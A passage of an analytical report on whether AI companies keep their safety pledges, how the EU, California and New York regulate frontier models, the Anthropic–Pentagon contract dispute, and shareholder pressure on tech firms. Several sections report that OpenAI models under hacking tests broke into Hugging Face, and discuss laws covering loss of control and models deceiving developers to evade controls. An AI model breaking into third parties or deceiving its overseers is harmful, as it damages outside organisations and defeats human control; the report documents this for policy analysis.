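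OpenAI then slowed the scaling-up of its models, paused reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also introduced monitoring that needs about 20% more computing power, and made this monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs.

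The pause on Astra lasted at most 24 days. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later in September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market.

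A short pause does not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, which was to stop until it had specified adequate safeguards, not for a fixed period. But OpenAI decided both how dangerous Astra, its next flagship product, was and what safeguards would be adequate. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while it decided whether Astra complied, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

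It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, so it had other reasons to slow down, including the police, its customers and possible lawsuits. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described broader protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors its models in all internal uses that involve tools. That monitoring would address the concern in the employees' emails, but it came after the break-in rather than after the warnings.

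### What made promises last or fail

The promises that companies kept, or were only slightly late in keeping, were mostly cheaper than the ones they dropped or disputed.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment | Chips it could use for products | No | By insiders' accounts, far less; OpenAI disagrees |
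| Google: a report on each significant model | A short delay or faster paperwork | Yes, on the day of release | About three weeks late |
| xAI: a revised framework within three months | Staff time | Yes, on a known date | Over three months late |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards at the threshold | More computing power, some wrongly refused requests | Partly | Kept, after narrowing the security standard |
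| Anthropic: no dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Possibly its place at the frontier | Partly | Withdrawn before it took effect |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Delay to its main product | Only if OpenAI disclosed the rating | A partial pause, then release |

Vague wording helped companies avoid an outright breach. OpenAI's 20% pledge is the best example, but there are others among the White House commitments. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The commitment required testing but set no minimum length, so one week of testing arguably complied. Several companies also paid outsiders to report flaws but did not cover important problems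 with the models themselves.

When a promise was clear and burdensome, companies used their power to change it. Anthropic published its changes, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. But public notice protects a promise only if the company would rather keep it than face the reaction to breaking it. Anthropic faced considerable criticism in February 2026 and did not restore the pause.

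Competitors influenced several of these decisions. Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping the pause, and OpenAI's executives wanted to release its models on time. In April 2025, OpenAI also revised its framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective.

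A reasonable argument for this clause is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents less harm and may just send customers to a careless rival. But a single careless competitor is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals, and each has a 90% chance of using comparable safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that OpenAI could consider loosening its requirements. If several companies have such clauses, one company's lapse could also lead the others to loosen their requirements in turn. The clause's conditions limit this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

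Public scrutiny was most effective at getting companies to produce documents. Google published its model card after press criticism, xAI finished its framework after watchdogs and rivals complained, and OpenAI released its technical report after other executives demanded details. Scrutiny had much less effect on the 20% pledge or Anthropic's pause, which would have required the companies to give up computing power or speed. OpenAI did slow its training in August 2026, but that was after a real attack on another company, and criticism alone might not have been enough.

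### Why newsworthy cases mislead

These cases do not show how often AI companies keep their promises, because journalists do not report kept and broken promises equally often. Suppose companies keep 80 of 100 costly promises and break 20. If the press reports 5% of the kept promises and 60% of the broken ones, readers will hear of 4 kept promises and 12 broken ones. Three-quarters of the promises they hear about will have been broken, although companies broke only a fifth.

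The cases are also biased in the other direction, because some failures never become public. Anyone could see that Google had not published a report, but the public learned about OpenAI's computing power only because staff spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares in the company. If another developer had given its safety team too little computing power and its employees had stayed quiet, the case would not appear in the table. The cases therefore probably overrepresent failures to publish relative to failures inside companies.

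OpenAI and Anthropic appear in these cases more often than other developers partly because they published detailed promises early and reporters and researchers watch them closely. Critics have little to compare with a company's conduct when its framework is vague or it has made no promises. Mistral, for example, had published no safety framework by December 2025, so nobody could accuse it of weakening one. Counting broken promises would therefore rank Mistral above Anthropic, although the scorecards ranked Anthropic higher.

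The evidence on kept promises is also biased, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies. Anthropic itself claims that its policy led it to build better safeguards, and Moonshot itself reported the test scores it gave up. Companies have much more reason to publicise their sacrifices than to mention promises that turned out to require none.

Researchers could get a fairer sample by listing every dated or conditional promise when a company makes it, rather than picking cases from the news. They could then check each promise on its date or whenever a new model approaches a threshold. The accord's first deadlines would be a good place to start, because they are the same for all six companies and nobody yet knows which companies will miss one.

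## How governments have regulated and directed AI so far

Governments have also made promises about AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They were to do so before the next summit, almost the same deadline companies had for their own Seoul commitments. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, but the governments agreed on no thresholds when they met in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain did not sign that summit's general declaration. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that such meetings have since turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

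Legislatures have achieved more than diplomats, though it has taken them years.

### How long the laws took

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable from | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
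| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Just under 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Over 1 year 9 months |
| US federal law on frontier models | Bills in 2025 and 2026 | None | None | Still open |

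(The Hoover Institution puts the start of New York's law in 2026, but KPMG, the accounting firm, gives 1 January 2027.)

The table is a little unfair to the EU because the European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, without rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules later and agreed on them in December 2023. The rules became enforceable two years and eight months after that agreement, and part of the wait was deliberate. Companies had legal duties from August 2025, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement would start a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

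The EU missed its own deadline for regulating high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. A week before those rules were due to apply, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed most of them by 16 months. The EU adopted the delay in less than eight months, compared with 38 months for the Act itself. The Act also required each of the 27 member states to name a contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai. Most member states were thus seven months late with a much simpler task than writing a safety framework, which xAI finished three months late in what critics reasonably called a broken promise.

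California appears to have regulated AI quickly partly because SB 53 was its second attempt. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law took effect 23 months after the first bill was introduced, but less than six months after the rewrite. A legislature can evidently move quickly once it has a settled bill that requires little beyond what companies already do.

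Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a year later Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Neither bill has become law.

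### What the frontier laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires such a developer to:

- publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its security and the risks of using models internally, and then follow it;
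- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

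The law also protects whistleblowers and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework is liable too, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. Its 2025 bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and National Law Review reported that the bill included fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment brought it close to California's law, a convergence that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the "Sacramento Effect". The amended act keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's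 law and adds an oversight office. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as the Illinois law's main addition.

| | EU AI Act, most capable models | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
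| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power over a model | Can demand access, changes or withdrawal | None | None |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's rules, but at most $1 million per violation under California's. The California fine would be 0.005% of its revenue, so the developer would probably worry more about bad publicity.

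The last row of the table matters most. A European regulator can order a developer to improve inadequate safeguards, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists access to models and corrective measures among the regulator's powers. California's attorney general can sue a developer for ignoring its own framework but cannot make it write a stricter one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intent", without verified compliance. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, in effect argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

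### The first test of enforcement

The summer's break-ins tested both sides' laws within months of the laws taking effect. Neither regulator discovered the attack on Hugging Face on its own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. This counts even if nobody is harmed, but the deception must materially raise the risk of catastrophe and must occur outside a test designed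 to provoke it.

The attack injured nobody, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply, and OpenAI's models were undergoing a test of their hacking ability at the time. State officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold, which points to a problem in how the law was drafted.

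OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. It also wants a serious incident to be defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would probably have covered OpenAI's own attack.

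In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that it would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, and let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. A second bill, SB 27, would go much further. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power a developer may spend on AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. If SB 27 passed, a state would set the pace of AI development as well as the safeguards.

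In May 2026, before the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers, OpenAI voluntarily gave the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that from August the Commission would obtain access if it needed to, IAPP reported. The powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

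The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is a change from voluntary disclosure, where the company decides when it has said enough. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the answers and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

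Any such investigation will have to establish that the AI Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and exempts much of the research and testing done before that point. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI also filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

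The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received questions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office.

Changes in disclosure are harder to see. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. A company may prefer to keep its legal document apart from its wider policy because it can be penalized for violating the legal one. Developers must now send California regular summaries of the risks of internal use, which none of the pledges required. But those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they will not raise companies' scores on transparency indexes. The emergency office must produce annual reports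 with anonymous totals starting in January 2027.

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards OpenAI's framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Vague wording had made it hard to show that companies had broken their pledges, and it may also make SB 53 hard for the attorney general to enforce.

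### Did the pledges prepare the law or delay it?

The safety framework began as an Anthropic policy and spread through the Seoul commitments. The EU put the idea into its code of practice in July 2025, and California made it a legal duty that September with SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature said that the major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The voluntary pledges gave legislators an existing kind of document to require, so they didn't have to invent one.

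Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act binds them either way. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from over 1,000 interested parties. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes compliance simpler and more predictable for them. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the law.

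This gives companies a reason to sign that they did not have with the 2023 White House commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first 26 signatories. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Mistral's signature suggests that the reason matters, because the company had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework without consequence, and the code also asks for one.

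The argument that voluntary pledges delayed legislation rests mainly on California's SB 1047. The bill would have required stronger safeguards and a means of shutting a model down. Eight Californian members of Congress intervened against it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its replacement, SB 53, "much narrower than its predecessor". Even SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Legislators ended up requiring roughly what the leading companies already did. In November 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom's administration itself recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch", though Newsom still says the veto was right at the time.

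If companies make voluntary pledges to forestall regulation, they should oppose bills that would make those pledges binding. OpenAI did so until its models attacked another company, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Much of the industry opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, but it would have lobbied with or without a pledge. The pledges probably made a disclosure law easier to pass, and may have made that law look sufficient when it wasn't.

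They explain much less about Congress, which has also been deadlocked over data protection for years.

### The fight over federal preemption

Congress has set no national standard for AI, and some of its members have tried to stop the states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

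In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so states could continue to regulate AI. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois followed with its own law the next July. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center finds the three state laws similar enough to form a coherent system, which weakens the complaint that companies face fifty different rulebooks.

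If Washington adopts incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as SB 53's, the law already allows California to let developers comply with those instead. The dispute is therefore about a weaker national rule, or none. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, adds a practical objection to copying the Californian law nationally. California can correct its statute within a year or two, as it is now trying to do, but Congress may take many years. If Congress had adopted SB 53 in 2025 and barred the states from adding to it, the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed would be much harder to close.

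### How existing law can enforce a promise

To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and important enough to affect the consumer's choices. In the late 1990s the FTC began to apply this test to privacy policies, which federal law did not require most websites to publish.

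The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

AI safety promises fit this test less well than privacy promises do. A person who uses a chatbot cares what happens to the conversation but may never have heard of the company's danger thresholds, so a lawyer would struggle to show that a false statement about those thresholds affected the purchase. The case would be stronger for business customers, who may ask about security before they sign. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face, for example, could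 hardly have avoided an attack by another company's test models.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but the FTC can use one to obtain internal emails and test records, which no scorecard has had access to.

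States have similar laws. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, saying the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the state's law on unfair practices and wants Altman held personally liable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating xAI, whose chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, and is building his office's AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). xAI said in January that it had added measures to refuse requests for such images.

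Enforcing safety commitments through deception law has the side effect of exposing the companies that promise the most to the most legal risk. Laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a safety framework.

### Policy that changes with the president

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Anthropic's promise to pause stayed in place longer, for 29 months, though critics cite it as proof that voluntary commitments do not last.

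The new administration first loosened federal oversight of AI and then partly restored it. It took office promising to remove barriers to AI, and it dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. By June 2026 it was inviting developers to submit models for federal vetting, and it later made limits on hacking ability a condition of release. A developer planning a new model in early 2025 could not have predicted which rules would apply when the model was ready. Statutes are a good alternative to executive orders because they take longer to undo, though they also take longer to make.

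### The dispute over military use

Governments also influence AI as customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use.

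Hegseth's department argued that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may legally buy. Both arguments have merit. It is uncomfortable for an unelected executive to decide what an army may do, but a company is normally free to refuse a sale.

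Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company's models were indispensable and the second that they were dangerous. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but it accepted the "lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

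The designation threatened other business besides the $200 million, because other military suppliers might have had to drop Anthropic too. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, since the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the president's instruction and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic barred from defence contracts but able to sell to other agencies. Despite the dispute, Anthropic signed the 2026 accord at the White House that September.

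The case is the clearest example so far of a company losing a customer over a safety commitment. After turning to another supplier, the government used a power meant for protecting the military from sabotage to discourage others from buying from Anthropic, which an ordinary customer could not have done. Anthropic's refusal did not by itself keep AI out of either use, because a competitor was ready to sign.

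### Public stakes in AI companies

Some proposals would make the public a part-owner of AI companies. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which a national fund would hold for all adult Americans. The tax was meant to spread the wealth from AI, not to supervise the technology.

The Trump administration has shown that a government can acquire stakes in companies quickly. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting promised subsidies into shares, with no seat on the board. Two months earlier it had accepted a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries no ordinary ownership but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. An Intel-style stake in an AI developer would bring the government money but no control. A golden share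 could in principle let it veto the release of a dangerous model, though it would bring in no money.

A financial stake could make a government a worse regulator. If it owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the treasury $5 billion, which could discourage officials from adopting the rule. They might also favour that developer over its rivals when awarding contracts. A golden share avoids this conflict, but it lets the president privately influence a company that may be building systems for the president's own government. A published statute that applied to every developer would be safer than either.

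### Competence and power

The evidence suggests that regulators are more competent than their long delays imply. They learned of the summer's incidents from the companies, had too few specialists and worked with definitions that did not fit what had happened. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, treats most such problems as choices that officials can still make well, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The European case supports this view. Within three months of receiving its powers, a small office had demanded answers that two leading developers had not volunteered. Officials now mainly need staff and access to information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners were still pressing EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

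How governments have used their power is more worrying. They acted fastest where they needed the least agreement. Congress has debated frontier AI for more than three years without passing a law on it, while the US executive cut off Anthropic on the day its deadline expired because the company refused to drop a restriction. This supports giving a regulator the power to block a dangerous model only if it must publish its reasons and defend them in court. It also counts heavily against state ownership, since Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and then ask a judge for protection because the government did not own it.

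## What institutional investors can change

AI companies already have private owners, who can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares.

Institutional investors manage other people's money and hold most of the shares in large American companies. A pension fund invests workers' retirement savings, a sovereign fund invests a state's wealth, and an asset manager such as BlackRock invests for many clients. Norway's fund, the largest sovereign fund, owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). An investor of that size owns part of nearly every large listed company, including rival AI developers and their suppliers.

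### How investors put pressure on a company

Investors usually begin with engagement, which means writing to or meeting a company's directors to ask for a change. Some publish their expectations in advance. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, published its expectations on AI in August 2023. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) summarises them as board accountability, transparency and explainability, and robust risk management. The International Corporate Governance Network, an investors' association, has a similar list that adds compliance with regulation, according to Hannes Snellman's *Responsible AI*.

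These expectations apply equally to a bank that uses AI to assess loans and a company that trains frontier models. A developer could have an expert board and a thorough risk process and still release a dangerous model to keep up with a rival. An investor in a developer would learn more by asking who can stop a release, and whether the board will share the results of the audits that the 2026 accord requires.

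If engagement fails, a shareholder can ask all the others to vote on a request at the annual meeting. These shareholder proposals do not legally bind a company, although it may feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

Shareholders can do more by replacing directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because large pension funds and asset managers voted for its candidates. Investors could also vote out directors who neglect AI safety, unless insiders hold most of the votes.

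Institutional investors can also sell their shares. RTÉ reported in February 2026 that the Norwegian fund uses language models to screen companies entering its portfolio for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud, and that it had sold some of these holdings before the wider market reacted. Selling early protects the fund's money but leaves the company with one fewer critical shareholder. An index fund, which holds every company in a market index, generally can't sell one of them in protest.

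Investors have the most leverage before they hand over new money, because they can attach conditions. The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That condition rewards faster building. An investor could just as easily make a payment depend on a completed safety audit.

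### AI proposals at five technology companies

Shareholders have voted on AI proposals at each of the five largest American technology companies that develop or sell AI widely, and every proposal has failed.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
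| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the data it uses to train AI | About 36% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | A report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | 20.1% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | The same | 18.4% |
| Meta, May 2026 | A report on the risks of its AI training data | 10.2% |
| Meta, May 2026 | A report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | 6.9% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% |
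| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The requests changed from year to year, so part of the decline may reflect weaker proposals rather than less concern about AI. Investors have also become less willing to support shareholder proposals in general. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that about 7% of proposals at American companies won a majority in 2026, half the previous year's share.

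None of the proposals in the table is about when a company would stop training a model or refuse to release it. They cover harms that are easier to describe to an ordinary shareholder, such as misinformation, misuse of data and energy bills. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a proposal on catastrophic risk.

There is little evidence that these votes changed what the companies did. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, but it had already promised the White House such a report. Apple joined the 2023 White House commitments five months after its vote, but no public record links the two. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta opposed the 2026 climate proposals, saying they already disclosed enough.

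Two Michigan pension funds led a lawsuit against Alphabet over its antitrust problems, and in 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle it by setting up a board committee on risk and compliance. It created the Risk and Compliance Committee that October. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, points out that Alphabet cited this committee when it opposed the proposal on its audit committee.

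### When insiders hold most of the votes

Companies with dual-class shares give founders or other insiders more votes per share than other investors. Suppose insiders hold a fraction i of the votes and all oppose a proposal, while a fraction f of the remaining votes supports it. If everyone votes, total support is

f × (1 − i).

If insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a shareholder proposal that 90% of the remaining votes support, it receives 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of the total. A newspaper would report a heavy defeat, even though outside investors overwhelmingly supported it. Once insiders hold more than half the votes, they can defeat a proposal even if every outsider supports it.

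Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7% of the company's votes. They own most of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each and carry 58.9% of all votes while making up 6.9% of the shares. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1% of the vote. If all the Class B shares opposed it, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes, about 96% of the other votes cast supported it. On the same assumption, the proposal on AI training data received about 38% of the other votes, compared with 12.2% overall, and the one on misinformation received about 29%, compared with 9.3% overall.

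Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60.8% of the company's votes. Holders of more than 92% of the votes took part in the 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. If Zuckerberg opposed the proposal on training data, the 10.2% of votes it received amount to roughly 30% of those cast by other shareholders.

Dual-class shares meant outsiders could not win at these two companies, but most outsiders voted against the AI proposals anyway. At IBM, where every share has one vote, an AI proposal received only 2.4% support, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

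Insiders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the federal rule, a company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if the latest vote was below 15%. At Alphabet, a proposal needs nearly half the outside votes to reach 15%. The proposal on training data received 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, so Alphabet may now be able to exclude it, even though more than a third of outside votes supported it.

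### Does pressure from investors work?

The best-known evidence for engagement comes from *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. The paper uses the private records of a large institutional investor that pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. About 18% of the investor's 2,152 attempts succeeded. In the year after the investor first made contact, the shares of companies that eventually agreed did about 7 percentage points better than those of similar-sized companies. Unsuccessful attempts had no clear effect on share prices. Success was more likely when a company cared about its reputation and could afford to change, and when investors worked together on environmental and social requests.

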